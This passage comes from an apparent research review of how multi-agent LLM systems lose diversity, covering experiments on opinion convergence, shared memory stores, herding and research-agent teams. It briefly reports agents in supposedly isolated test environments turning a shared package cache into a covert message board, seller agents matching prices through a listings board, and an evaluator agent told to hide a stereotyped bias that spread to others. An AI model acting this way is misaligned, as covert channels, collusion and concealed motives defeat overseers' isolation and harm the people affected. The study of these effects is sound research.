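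In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. If the agents had averaged their opinions, they would have ended near neutral, since the two sides were equally strong at the start. Solo agents became more moderate over the ten rounds, while groups on average became more extreme, so contact had an effect that drift alone did not. Three changes to the prompts mostly delayed the convergence without preventing it.

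It is less clear which aspect of the contact mattered. Each agent in the fully connected network received 24 other replies in its prompt, while a solo agent received none, so the group agents read much longer prompts with many more arguments about the topic. Fadel and colleagues say their design identifies exposure to other agents as the source of the extra loss, but not how that exposure causes it. They had no runs in which agents read equally long texts from other sources.

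These experiments had no lasting store either, although the fully connected network comes close to one. Every agent's prompt contained the same 25 replies, one of its own and 24 from others, as if they all read a message board that was wiped after each round. With a lasting store, old entries would also remain available, and the system would select which entries to retrieve. The experiments can't show whether either of these differences would reduce diversity further.

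*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* attributes lost diversity mainly to how agents are connected and influence one another, rather than to a weakness of the models. The extra loss in the groups supports this view, but the solo agents lost variance without any connections.

### A thousand rounds of conversation

Ten rounds may be too few for drift to appear. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues had three agents talk for 1,000 rounds. The agents had no task, topic or roles. They were told only that they existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do as they liked. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

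The researchers pooled all the text from each ten-round interval, embedded it and measured its cosine distance from the first interval. This distance rose at first and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the second half of the runs. The vocabulary kept growing throughout. In the last 200 rounds, the agents introduced 0.70 new words per 100, about twice the rate expected from drawing words at random in proportion to their frequency in the run. In a separate comparison matched for topic and length, human discussions on Reddit moved an average of 0.140 further from their starting points than the models' discussions did.

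None of these figures shows whether the three agents became more like each other, because each interval mixes text from all of them. A constant distance from the start doesn't prove that the conversation narrowed either, since it could keep changing subject without getting any further from where it began. A version of the Vendi Score, scaled for the number of texts, gives better evidence of narrowing. It fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs, but this is a small drop, and the score still combines the differences between agents with the variety in what each agent says. What Kong and colleagues call semantic collapse is a limit on the range of a whole conversation, not homogenisation within a team.

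They also ran a single agent that read only its own earlier output. Its distance from the start rose and levelled off in the same way. In all four models they tested, its average distance did not differ significantly from that of three agents in conversation. This levelling off can therefore happen without agents influencing each other.

Results were less uniform across separate runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, runs of a single agent resembled each other more than runs of three agents did. For these models, contact seems to have increased diversity between runs, as visible counts did in the song experiment. But the common prior remained detectable to the end. The researchers trained a classifier on shorter runs to recognise which of five models had written a text. On the 1,000-round runs, it gave the correct model an average probability of 0.72 to 0.99, depending on the model, compared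 with 0.20 by chance.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the levelling-off comes from how language models continue text. Parts of a model called induction heads detect earlier occurrences of the current word and make whatever followed it then more likely. When the researchers replayed transcripts through Llama 3 8B, they found 759 such events, and in 61% of them the usual earlier continuation was the model's top prediction. They also reduced this model's bias towards agreeing with people by 58% by altering its internal activity, but its conversations did not become more diverse. Both findings are consistent with a process that does not require social pressure, although they come from one small model and the replay does not prove that induction heads caused the narrowing.

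The researchers tried 13 kinds of intervention, including mixing models, varying the prompts and choosing words more randomly. None reliably increased the range of coherent conversation. Training a model to produce diverse output did increase the distance between separate runs, but only because each run ended up repeating its own kind of nonsense.

One of the interventions removed the agents' long-term memory. This memory was private, because each agent stored its past interactions in its own vector database. The agents also had a buffer of recent conversation, and by default they broadcast their messages to each other. The researchers switched off the databases for one model, GPT-4-mini, but kept the buffer and the broadcasts. This reduced semantic diversity, most clearly between separate runs, where the distance fell by 0.178 from roughly 0.28.

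This result suggests that private long-term memory did not keep the conversations narrow. It may even have made separate runs more different from one another, since each run's databases contained that run's own history. Without them, the agents may have relied more on their common prior. But the experiment did not test shared memory, because no version of it had a common store. Testing sharing would require replacing the three databases with a single one and keeping everything else the same.

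### The same interface with a private store

Removing a shared memory store stops agents from reading each other's entries, but it also removes instructions and tools and shortens the prompt. In one control, Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted the paragraph that described the store, along with the operations for listing, reading and writing entries. An agent might behave differently after such a change even if it had never read another agent's entry.

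A later, preregistered experiment avoided this problem. Each agent had the same prompt and operations as before, but could see only the entries it had written itself. Nothing in the instructions revealed whether the store was private or shared. A run counted as a joint success if the two agents that each held half of the calculation both submitted the right answer.

With GPT-6 Astra, joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs with a shared store to 0 of 50 with private stores, and from 47 of 50 to 0 of 50 in the second researcher's independent implementation. The agents with half of the calculation wrote to the store in every run of both versions, so a difference in note-taking can't explain the result. They kept checking their private stores for a value that never arrived, so they used these stores more than the shared one, with an average of 6.2 operations per agent against 5.0 in one implementation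 and 8.5 against 5.3 in the other.

This is the cleanest control for shared memory, but the experiment measures information flow, not homogenisation. Each agent needed the other's half, so the outcome shows whether information passed between them. When both agents succeeded, they submitted the same number, such as 1326. A similarity measure would count this as convergence caused by the shared store, although the store only enabled both agents to get the right answer. To study homogenisation, researchers could keep the control but use a task with several reasonable approaches.

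They would also need to record who wrote each entry. In one version of the main experiment, GPT-5 Nano agents never listed what was in the store, yet they read 76 values that other agents had written. In 61 of these cases, the agent was looking for its own note under a name such as "calc" or "temp", but another agent had since overwritten it under the same name. The common prior had led the agents to choose the same labels, so they read each other's notes by accident.

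Other comparisons of private and shared memory are harder to interpret. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, each agent with private memory reads a summary instead of the original documents and messages. With shared memory, the agents read shared summaries as well as the originals. Any difference in behaviour between the two setups could come from the sharing, the longer prompt or the original documents.

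Wu and colleagues compared private, shared and hybrid memory stores, all condensed on the same schedule. On coding tasks, private stores gave the best results on all three performance measures. They suggest that agents with a shared store retrieved procedures written for other roles. But Wu and colleagues did not measure how alike the agents were, and a team can perform better without being more diverse.

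### A design that would isolate the store

An experiment could combine the matched starts of Fadel and colleagues with the private stores of Abrahamsson and colleagues. Suppose five agents work on the electricity forecast for ten rounds without messaging each other. In every round, each agent makes four attempts and writes an entry about each one. Its next prompt contains the task, its latest attempt and four entries retrieved from a store. The researchers generate the first round once, then continue from it under each of four conditions.

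| Condition | What the software puts in an agent's store each round |
|---|---|
| No store | Nothing; the prompt contains unrelated text of the same length |
| Private store | The agent's own four entries |
| Colleagues' entries, no overlap | One entry from each colleague, and no two agents receive the same one |
| Shared store | One entry from each colleague, and all of an author's colleagues receive the same one |

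The last two conditions differ only in how much the agents' stores overlap. Each agent has four colleagues and writes four entries a round. In the condition without overlap, each colleague gets a different entry. In the shared store, the software picks one of the four entries at random and makes it available to all four colleagues. Both conditions give an agent four new entries a round, all written by other agents, but in the shared store any two agents have three of those four in common.

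Suppose the researchers measure diversity as the fraction of agent pairs that use different methods in the last round, and the average over many runs is 0.60 with no store, 0.62 with private stores, 0.50 with colleagues' entries and no overlap, and 0.30 with the shared store. Sharing lowers diversity by 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. Of this, 0.12 comes from reading colleagues' entries instead of one's own, and 0.20 comes from reading the same entries as everyone else.

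The condition without overlap is worth including because the total effect of sharing can combine two opposite effects. If diversity in that condition were 0.75 instead of 0.50, sharing would still lower diversity by 0.32 overall. But colleagues' entries would have raised it by 0.13, perhaps because agents avoided methods that others had tried, and overlap would have lowered it by 0.45. The remedy would then be to give each agent a different set of colleagues' entries, because private stores would remove the gain from those entries too. Researchers could also increase the overlap in steps, as Song did with trading agents.

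Different entries may contain the same advice. If all four of an agent's attempts used trees, each of its four colleagues would read a different entry recommending trees. The researchers should therefore report how many methods appear in the material each agent received and how many entries were identical.

Prompts should be similar in length across conditions. A limit on the length of entries keeps the three conditions with a store comparable. The condition without a store needs filler, which should differ for each agent because identical filler would itself be shared text. Even unrelated text can have an effect. When Kong and colleagues added unrelated passages to their agents' prompts every 30 rounds, the conversations temporarily moved to new topics. Comparing private and shared stores is therefore more reliable than comparing either with no store, because it needs no filler.

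The effect of network density, the proportion of possible links between agents that exist, can also be mistaken for an effect of shared memory. A shared store lets every agent read every other, while a conversation may connect each agent to only a few, so comparing the two would change density as well as the medium. Results from Fadel and colleagues show how hard it is to separate density from other features of a network. Their fully connected groups ended with less variance than the small-world groups in 24 of 36 cases and with more in ten, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the opinions the agents themselves declared. The block network also ended closer to the fully connected one, although its agents had about as many neighbours as those in the small-world network. In the proposed design, each agent reads four colleagues both with and without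 overlap, so density stays the same.

Researchers should first test all four conditions without direct messages, which they could add later. Conversation alone might make the agents so similar that the store has no further effect. The fully connected groups lost 86% of their variance even without a lasting store.

Agents must also have nowhere to leave traces except their private stores. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments found a shared cache of software packages and turned it into a message board. The evaluator METR counted about 1,200 agents on it. In Anthropic's pricing game, competing sellers with no direct channel to each other still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Giving each agent its own files and caches, and logging everything it reads, would make such leaks easier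 to prevent or detect.

To test whether feedback matters, researchers could add a condition in which the shared store holds only entries from another team of agents that had already finished, so that nothing the tested agents wrote could come back to them. If the tested agents still became just as alike, reading the same material would be enough to explain the similarity, without a loop in which popular strategies gain more copies.

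### Counting team runs instead of agents

Suppose researchers run four teams of 25 agents with shared memory and four with private memory. They have 200 agents but only eight independent observations, because the agents on a team have influenced each other. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting them as 200 observations. It advises researchers to find the level at which experimental conditions are independently redrawn, and to summarise each independent run with one number. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise treats the session or run as the unit when researchers repeat a test, because replies in a session share a history.

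Counting agents that share memory as if they were independent overstates the evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard measure of this overstatement, the design effect. It equals $1+\rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of agents on a team and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent agents, and the same calculation applies to forecasters with correlated errors. For 100 agents in four teams of 25, a correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 13, so the 100 agents are worth about eight independent ones. If the agents on each team are identical, the correlation is 1 and the 100 agents are worth four. The overstatement therefore grows as shared memory makes the agents on a team more alike.

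Diversity is a property of a team, so each run yields one score. The 300 pairs of agents in a team of 25 can't be counted as separate observations, because they are no more independent than the agents are. In the proposed design, the four runs that continue the same first round form a matched set. The researchers would calculate the differences between conditions within each set, then average them over the sets.

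Fadel and colleagues use their 36 combinations of model, topic and seed as the unit of analysis. Even these are not fully independent, because combinations with the same seed have the same networks and assigned opinions. Chance also had a large influence, so we could learn very little from one run per condition. They sorted the groups' final states into five classes, from full consensus to no more loss of diversity than agents show when working alone. For a given model, topic and network, the runs with the three different seeds ended in the same class in only 8 of 36 cases.

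Three runs is also a small sample. Kong and colleagues found that the standard error of their between-run diversity score averaged 0.066 with three runs per model and 0.033 with six. For their significance tests, they grouped the observations by run or by pair of runs. This is the right approach, but it needs many groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The memory test had only three runs with memory and three without, and the pairs of runs overlapped, so its p-value of 0.003 for between-run diversity is probably too low.

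Excluding runs can also bias the result. Both implementations of the key-value experiment excluded runs in which an agent that held half of the calculation gave replies the software couldn't parse. With GPT-5.4 Mini and a shared store, agents read each other's entries in 33 of 50 valid runs in one implementation but only 6 of 29 in the other. The second implementation rejected many replies that contained several actions at once. About half of these began by writing to the store, so the exclusions removed agents that were about to share something. A study of homogenisation could lose its most affected teams in the same way, so it should report how many runs it excluded from each condition and what the agents in them did.

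Smaller effects require more matched sets to detect. For the fully connected network, Fadel and colleagues estimated a loss beyond solo of 0.249 from 36 sets, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.196 to 0.303. They think their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. If results from a shared store varied as much, 36 sets would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 but could easily miss one of 0.05.

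## Experiments with shared records, documents and messages

In some experiments on shared material, the agents can't exchange messages and are linked only by a set of documents or a running tally. In others, everything an agent writes goes to the whole team, so reading the shared record and taking part in a conversation are the same thing. The experiments without conversation best show what a shared source does by itself.

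### Trading agents that read the same documents

Song ran trading agents on past cryptocurrency prices, minute by minute. The agents received identical market data, traded under fixed, conservative risk limits and could not communicate. Each agent also retrieved documents to inform its trades, and Song varied only how much these documents overlapped between agents.

As the ratio went from 0 to 1, the mean pairwise correlation between the agents' actions rose steadily from 0.04 to 0.41, so full overlap made the agents much more alike but far from identical. If agents only bought or sold, and did each half the time, two agents would make the same choice 52% of the time at a correlation of 0.04 and about 70% of the time at 0.41.

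The shared documents explain this increase, because the agents couldn't talk to each other and their common prior and the price data stayed the same throughout. The prior and the prices affect the starting level, which was low here. In another trading experiment, described earlier, the strategies of isolated agents already had correlations of 0.74 or more, which would have left little room for shared documents to raise them.

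Song's agents only read the documents, so no strategy could become more common in the store. The rise to 0.41 therefore came only from reading the same documents, without the feedback loop of the urn model. Agents that also wrote to the store might become more alike, or less alike if they used it to avoid each other's trades.

More overlap also made the agents' combined position more volatile, as expected from the higher correlation. If the positions of $N$ agents are equally variable, the variance of the total is proportional to the design effect defined earlier, $1+(N-1)\rho$. For ten agents, raising $\rho$ from 0.04 to 0.41 multiplies this variance by 4.69/1.36, or about 3.4. More overlap did not systematically raise the agents' profits.

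A backtest replays past prices, which don't respond to the agents' trades. It can therefore show that agents tend to trade in the same direction, but not what their trading would do to a market. Song concludes that shared information can make a system of agents fragile. But in a backtest, a wave of selling can't lower the price, so it can't set off more selling or attract buyers through a lower price.

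The simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) does respond to its agents' actions, through prices, capacities and ratings. The agents' agreement was extreme on the first day because they ran on the same model, but how long it lasted depended on the market's rules. Song's correlations are therefore better evidence of how agents first react to shared documents than of how they would behave once their own trades had moved the price.

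### A running count of other agents' choices

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues includes the feedback that Song's design lacks. It follows Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people in parallel online markets downloaded songs by unknown bands. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It looked through 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Agents acted one at a time and never exchanged messages.

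Each of the 13 models had one independent world without counts, eight worlds that showed counts and listed titles in random order, and eight that showed counts and ranked titles by popularity. In all, 168,480 agents took part. The shared record contained the agents' choices but not their reasons.

Showing agents the counts moved every model's recommendations away from what its agents chose independently. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large as in the human data when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were ranked. Models that don't reason in text before they answer diverged 2.4 times as much as those that do when the songs were in random order, and 3.2 times as much when they were ranked.

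In the table, "Own taste" is the correlation between songs' shares of recommendations in the influenced worlds and their shares in the independent world. "Early choices" is the correlation between songs' shares among the first 30 agents in a world and their shares among all later agents.

| Population | Own taste, counts only | Own taste, counts and ranking | Early choices, counts only | Early choices, counts and ranking |
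|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

When people saw counts without a ranking, their independent taste predicted a song's success much better than the first 30 choices did. For the models, the early choices were the better predictor both with and without a ranking, except in GPT-5's unranked worlds. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later shares in the ranked worlds almost perfectly (0.998), while independent taste hardly predicted them (0.118).

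Early and later agents would resemble each other to some extent even without counts, because they have a common prior. But the common prior can't explain why parallel worlds ended up with different hits, since unpredictability was close to zero without counts and rose in every model once counts were visible. The prompt's wording can't explain the different hits either, because all eight worlds in a condition used the same wording. The worlds differed in the history each had built up, so the shared record was responsible.

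A record of popularity does less damage if later agents correct early accidents. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which was closer to the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds, and in the unranked worlds the correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away, and the average change in the ranked worlds was near zero. The models might still have corrected early accidents in longer runs.

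The comparison with people is rough. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also chose how many songs to try, and in the unranked markets they saw a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could measure how much of the gap comes from these differences.

The Gini coefficient comes closer than divergence to measuring lost diversity within a group. It measures how unequal the songs' shares are, from 0 when all are equal to almost 1 when one song takes everything. When no counts were shown, it averaged 0.45 for the models and 0.19 for people. So the agents' common prior had already concentrated their choices more than people's before any contact.

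| Population | Rise in Gini coefficient, counts only | Rise in Gini coefficient, counts and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning models | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Other models | 0.34 | 0.44 |

By this measure, reasoning models lost less diversity to the shared counts than people did.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between divergence and a general index of capability was −0.85 with ranked songs and −0.55 with unranked songs, the latter just short of conventional significance. The correlations for unpredictability relative to each model's independent baseline were −0.73 and −0.72. Capability and reasoning largely went together in this sample, so it is hard to tell which matters. Newer models may herd less on a task like this one, but the agents faced no messages, incentives or social pressure. Hashemi and colleagues expect that harder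 tasks with stronger influences could make cascades more likely again.

The herding depended partly on the format of the record. Ranking the songs increased unpredictability in 12 of the 13 models. When agents could read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four, both divergence and unpredictability fell, though the pattern across models stayed the same. Making the non-reasoning models' replies less random did not reduce their herding in the ranked worlds. A tendency to pick titles near the top of a list could explain part of the ranking effect, but most models chose fairly evenly from all positions in the independent world.

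### Traders that relied on their own evidence

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a US Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee, suggests the opposite. It repeated a herding experiment, using language models in place of the 32 finance professionals. Eight agents took turns trading an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and could see the current price and every earlier trade. That list of trades was a shared record, although the agents didn't talk to each other.

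Each agent stated what it would do under either signal before learning which one it had received. An agent that would buy in both cases is ignoring its signal. Hansen and Lee call this herding if most earlier trades were purchases, and contrarian trading if most were sales.

The experiments used three pricing rules. When the price fully reflected earlier trades, following the crowd was never worthwhile. AI agents followed their own signal completely in 61% of decisions, and the professionals did so in 46%. When the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been the best choice in more than a third of the agents' decisions, but they never herded. They followed their signal in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for people.

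The third rule held the price at 50, as in the classic information cascade setting. The agents still followed their own signal more than 99% of the time, although herding would have been optimal in about a third of decisions. So their reluctance to herd can't be due to price changes making the crowd's choice less attractive.

The agents' written explanations suggest a simpler reason. In nearly two thirds of them, the agent valued the asset from its signal alone, at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one. In one round, after four sales in a row had lowered the price to 15.52, two agents said they would buy even with a bad signal. One explained that the asset was worth 30, overlooking what the four sales implied about other traders' signals. The same mistake accounts for the trades that agents sometimes made whatever their signal under the first pricing rule, all of which went against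 the crowd.

The agents could follow the crowd when the prompt told them that doing so was optimal. With that guidance and slowly adjusting prices, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The models and the record had not changed, so the instructions determined whether the record made the agents more alike.

Several differences could explain why Hashemi and colleagues found so much more herding than Hansen and Lee. Hansen and Lee's traders had private evidence with a stated accuracy, from which they could calculate what the asset was worth. An agent choosing among song titles had only a vague musical preference and no correct answer to find, so the counts were its clearest information. This fits the earlier finding that models gave other agents' decisions the most weight when the evidence was least accurate.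 A trader also saw at most seven earlier trades, while the song counts combined the choices of several hundred agents. Hansen and Lee also used older models (Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro). No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time.

The two studies also define herding differently. Hansen and Lee do not count agents as herding if they act alike because they have similar information or run on the same model. One of their tests shows how strong the effect of a shared model can be. They relabelled the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and stated this clearly in the instructions. Claude 3.5 agents still bought on bad news and sold on good, so every decision was wrong. They behaved identically purely because of their common prior, without imitating one another. Claude 3.7 was hardly affected.

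Relying on private evidence keeps agents different only if the evidence differs. In Hansen and Lee's market, two agents that follow separate signals make the same trade $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time. If both followed the same signal, they would always make the same trade. This may reconcile Song's results with Hansen and Lee's. Song's agents may have relied just as heavily on what they retrieved, but with full overlap they all retrieved the same thing.

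### Team size and communication in idea generation

When agents send each other messages, it is harder to separate the shared record from the conversation. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, teams discuss a research topic over several rounds and then turn the discussion into one proposal. Most teams have three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each Vendi Score compares 50 proposals on one topic, each from a separate team, so it measures between-run diversity. The scores are averaged over 20 topics.

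The paper divides this score by the number of agents per team, and the result falls from 1.03 for teams of three to 0.47 for teams of seven. The paper interprets the fall as a sign that each new agent overlaps more with the existing ones, but most of it comes from dividing by a larger number.

| Agents per team | Vendi Score of 50 proposals | Score per agent | Score per agent if the Vendi Score had stayed at 3.09 |
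|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.09 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 3.37 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The proposals became slightly more varied as teams grew. The Vendi Score rose by 7% between three and seven agents, and it rose for 17 of the 20 topics. Dividing the score by team size is hard to justify, because each team contributes one proposal however many members it has. The score could in principle reach 50, so there is no reason to expect one distinct proposal per agent. Still, enlarging a team adds little variety for the extra agents it requires. The score compares finished proposals from different teams, so it doesn't measure whether the members of a large team repeat each other.

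The paper also concludes that dense communication makes teams converge too early. It recommends the nominal group technique, in which everyone writes down ideas before seeing anyone else's. But in its most controlled comparisons, agents that first wrote without seeing each other's ideas produced less varied proposals than agents that all saw the full conversation from the start.

| Model and assigned role | Vendi Score, full history | Vendi Score, blind writing first |
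|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

For the senior researchers, full history gave the higher score on all 20 topics. For the students, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The schedules also differed in other ways. In the blind-writing version, for example, one agent acted as leader and stayed out of the middle rounds.

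A third format, the paper's standard discussion, scored only 1.66 with GPT-5.1. According to the paper's general procedure, agents in this format also read earlier messages, so the density of communication is unlikely to explain its much lower score. How the format ranks with DeepSeek-V3 is unclear because the published results contradict each other. A test of different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, gives teams of senior researchers a score of 3.09, but a comparison with mixed-model teams implies 1.66 for what appears to be the same setup.

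Blind writing may still increase diversity within a team. When the paper tracked the discussions, the blind-writing teams began with the most varied contributions. The opposite result between teams may arise because an agent writing alone produces whatever its model usually suggests for the topic, so every team starts from much the same set of ideas. With a full history, the first speaker can pull everyone towards one idea, and that idea varies from team to team. The paper did not test this explanation, but the song experiment followed the same pattern, with agreement inside each world and different hits across worlds.

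The form of the conversation clearly affected the proposals in these experiments, since the model and the roles stayed the same within each row of the table. The experiments can't show what a shared store adds, because the transcript that all agents read is both the conversation and the record. The common prior also seems to limit diversity. Under every schedule, 50 proposals from separate teams had a Vendi Score of little more than 3, though this probably understates the number of distinct ideas because proposals on one topic share so much vocabulary.

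### Teams that broadcast every round

Ganesh and colleagues studied teams in which each round's output went to every member. In code generation, one agent wrote a program and four reviewers rated its security, efficiency, correctness and readability. In hiring, four evaluators assessed a résumé, and the software simply joined their assessments and sent them to everyone. In peer review, three reviewers discussed a paper with an agent playing its author, while a meta-reviewer summarised the discussion. Each team worked for five rounds, and the researchers repeated every run ten times with different random seeds.

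In most settings, the variance of the agents' scores fell by at least half. By the last round, the average score was changing less than about a fifth as much as it had at first. In some cases, the average had also drifted up to half a point towards one end of the scale.

These trends come from comparing later rounds with earlier ones, so they don't show how much the broadcast contributed. In the opinion experiments by Fadel and colleagues, agents working alone lost 44% of their variance, which is nearly as large a fall. In code generation, the author improves the program between rounds in response to criticism, so reviewers who started with different complaints may agree because the faults are gone.

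#### Shared blind spots in code

The teams wrote safer code over time. A standard scanner found up to 50% fewer security flaws in later versions. But among programs that the reviewers rated at least 3 out of 5 for readiness, some kinds of flaw became more common, including open redirects, in which a website sends visitors to an address without checking where the address came from.

A flaw can become rarer overall and still get past the reviewers more often. For example, 100 programs might contain it in the first round, of which reviewers approve 20, and only 60 in the last round, of which they approve 50. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the increases both to author agents that keep reintroducing the same flaws and to reviewers that become overconfident.

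Many of these flaws grew more common in teams running on quite different models. The teams had no contact with each other, so a shared record can't explain why they had the same weaknesses. The better explanation is the common prior, shared here by models from different developers. The broadcast may have made the reviewers more lenient, but testing that would require reviewers that see each new version of the program without seeing one another's ratings. Whatever the cause, if many companies use such teams, an attacker who finds one flaw could exploit it in many unrelated programs.

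#### Bias that outlasts its source

The hiring experiment gives the clearest evidence of influence between agents. Ganesh and colleagues created 200 pairs of job descriptions and résumés. They made 40 versions of each résumé that differed only in details suggesting gender and ethnicity, such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. For two rounds, they instructed one evaluator to favour candidates according to stereotypes about the occupation, hide this motive and write confident assessments.

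The other evaluators' scores shifted in the same direction, even though their own instructions never mentioned stereotypes. The bias remained after the researchers removed the biased agent's instruction. In a test with one model, longer exposure left more bias behind, and bias introduced early affected the final scores more than bias introduced late. Since the effect depended on when and for how long the biased agent was active, its messages explain the shift much better than a prejudice already present in the model.

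The persistence of the bias resembles the feedback loop of a shared memory. Evaluators read each round's assessments in the next round, so those that have absorbed the bias keep passing it to one another after the biased instruction is removed. Researchers could test this by deleting the earlier assessments when they remove the instruction. If the bias then disappeared, those assessments had been sustaining it, since little else could carry it forward.

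This result also shows why agreement is a poor safeguard. A company might use four evaluators so that three can outvote one that makes a mistake. But if the three read the fourth's confident assessment before scoring, their votes are no longer independent checks on it.

#### Widening gaps in peer review

The peer-review experiment used 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The agents' scores for each paper grew closer together over the rounds, but the average scores of different research areas moved further apart. The same areas gained or lost with every model. Agents can therefore agree more with each other while the team as a whole scores research areas more differently.

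Ganesh and colleagues interpret the gap as a bias that strengthens through discussion. The same areas gained or lost across models, which suggests a common prior, and the gap grew over the rounds, which suggests that something in the process amplifies that prior. However, average scores by area don't show that the gap is unfair, because the papers in some areas may have been better. A comparison with reviewers that work alone for five rounds would show how much of the growth depends on discussion.

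#### New seeds and mixed models

Rerunning a team with a new random seed changed its scores and how it wrote its code, but the same problems came back. A new seed changes which words a model picks but not its prior, so this result also suggests that the problems come from the prior.

Mixing models didn't remove the problems either. The researchers tried all six ways of assigning an author and its reviewers from three models, and certain flaws still grew more common. In the hiring experiment, they gave each evaluator a different model and made each one the biased evaluator in turn, and the bias still spread. Evidently, agents can influence one another through a shared record even when they run on different models.

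In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, mixing models increased diversity. Teams of three simulated first-year students running on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average Vendi Score of 3.40, compared with 2.76 for similar teams running only on DeepSeek-V3. The mixed teams scored higher on 19 of 20 topics. A smaller test of the mixed teams on five topics gave only 2.64, but it used 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, and Vendi Scores tend to be lower for smaller sets.

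The Vendi Score rises when teams propose a wider range of ideas, whereas Ganesh and colleagues checked whether specific flaws and biases survived. Models from different developers may well suggest different research projects and still all miss the same unsafe redirect. Anyone who mixes models to catch mistakes should therefore measure how often the models make the same mistake.

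## Shared logs in teams of research agents

A research agent changes a program, a dataset or a hypothesis, runs a test that may take minutes or hours, reads the score and tries again. Teams of these agents often share a log of attempts and results, sometimes with notes and code. Because the teams run for hours or days, an early entry has far more chances to influence later work than it would in a five-round discussion.

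A few studies have run teams of research agents with and without letting the agents see each other's work. These are some of the most direct comparisons available, but their results conflict.

### Isolated agents make the same discoveries

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had agents improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the trained model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. In the full system, three analysts proposed experiments and six other agents ran them. All nine could read the best program so far, every result, a registry of dead ends and a discussion forum. In one control, six agents worked from the same starting program without seeing each other's work.

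Within two experiments, five of these six isolated agents found the same first improvement, which was to halve the batch size (the amount of text the program processes before each update). Gao and colleagues estimate that duplicates used up about a third of the control's 50 experiments. The full team's first improvement was also to halve the batch size, but one agent found it and the others could use it. The isolated agents had no contact, so their agreement must have come from their common prior and starting point.

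The isolated agents duplicated each other's work at the start, but those that got further then diverged and ended with incompatible programs. The isolated agents' best score was 0.9833, against 0.9777 for the full team. Repeats of the same setup typically differ by only about 0.0007, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers ran this control only once, and it also lacked the three analysts.

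*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison. In its system, ASCollab, 16 GPT-4o agents explored public cancer data for 40 rounds without a set question. In every round, each agent wrote a report on a new finding and other agents reviewed it. The better half of the reports entered an archive that all agents could search. In the control, agents kept their private memories but had neither the archive nor the directory of other agents, so they also could not collaborate.

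The researchers then compared the 25 highest-rated findings from each version. Almost half of the independent agents' findings overlapped substantially, and the researchers had to filter them to get 25 distinct ones. The team with the archive had no duplicates in its top 25, and its findings involved a wider range of genes.

The control removed the archive, the directory and collaboration together, so any of the three could explain the difference. Selection may also have contributed to it. Reviewers scored originality and could search the archive, so a repeated finding would probably have received a low rating and missed the top 25. Counting the repeats among all 640 reports from a run would show whether the agents themselves proposed fewer duplicates.

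### Removing the log from a team of specialists

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to removing only the log. The task again involved training a small language model, with limits of ten minutes for training and 16 megabytes for file size. Ten agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each specialised in one part of the training program, such as the architecture or learning schedule. At the start of a session, each agent received a leaderboard, a summary of earlier ideas and the ten most recent attempts. In the control, the agents could still start from the best program and see its score, but they could not read about earlier attempts.

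The researchers counted ideas by comparing the wording of the hypotheses the agents submitted. They grouped hypotheses with a cosine similarity of at least 0.30 and calculated an effective number of ideas from the entropy of the groups. Each row of the table covers 200 attempts.

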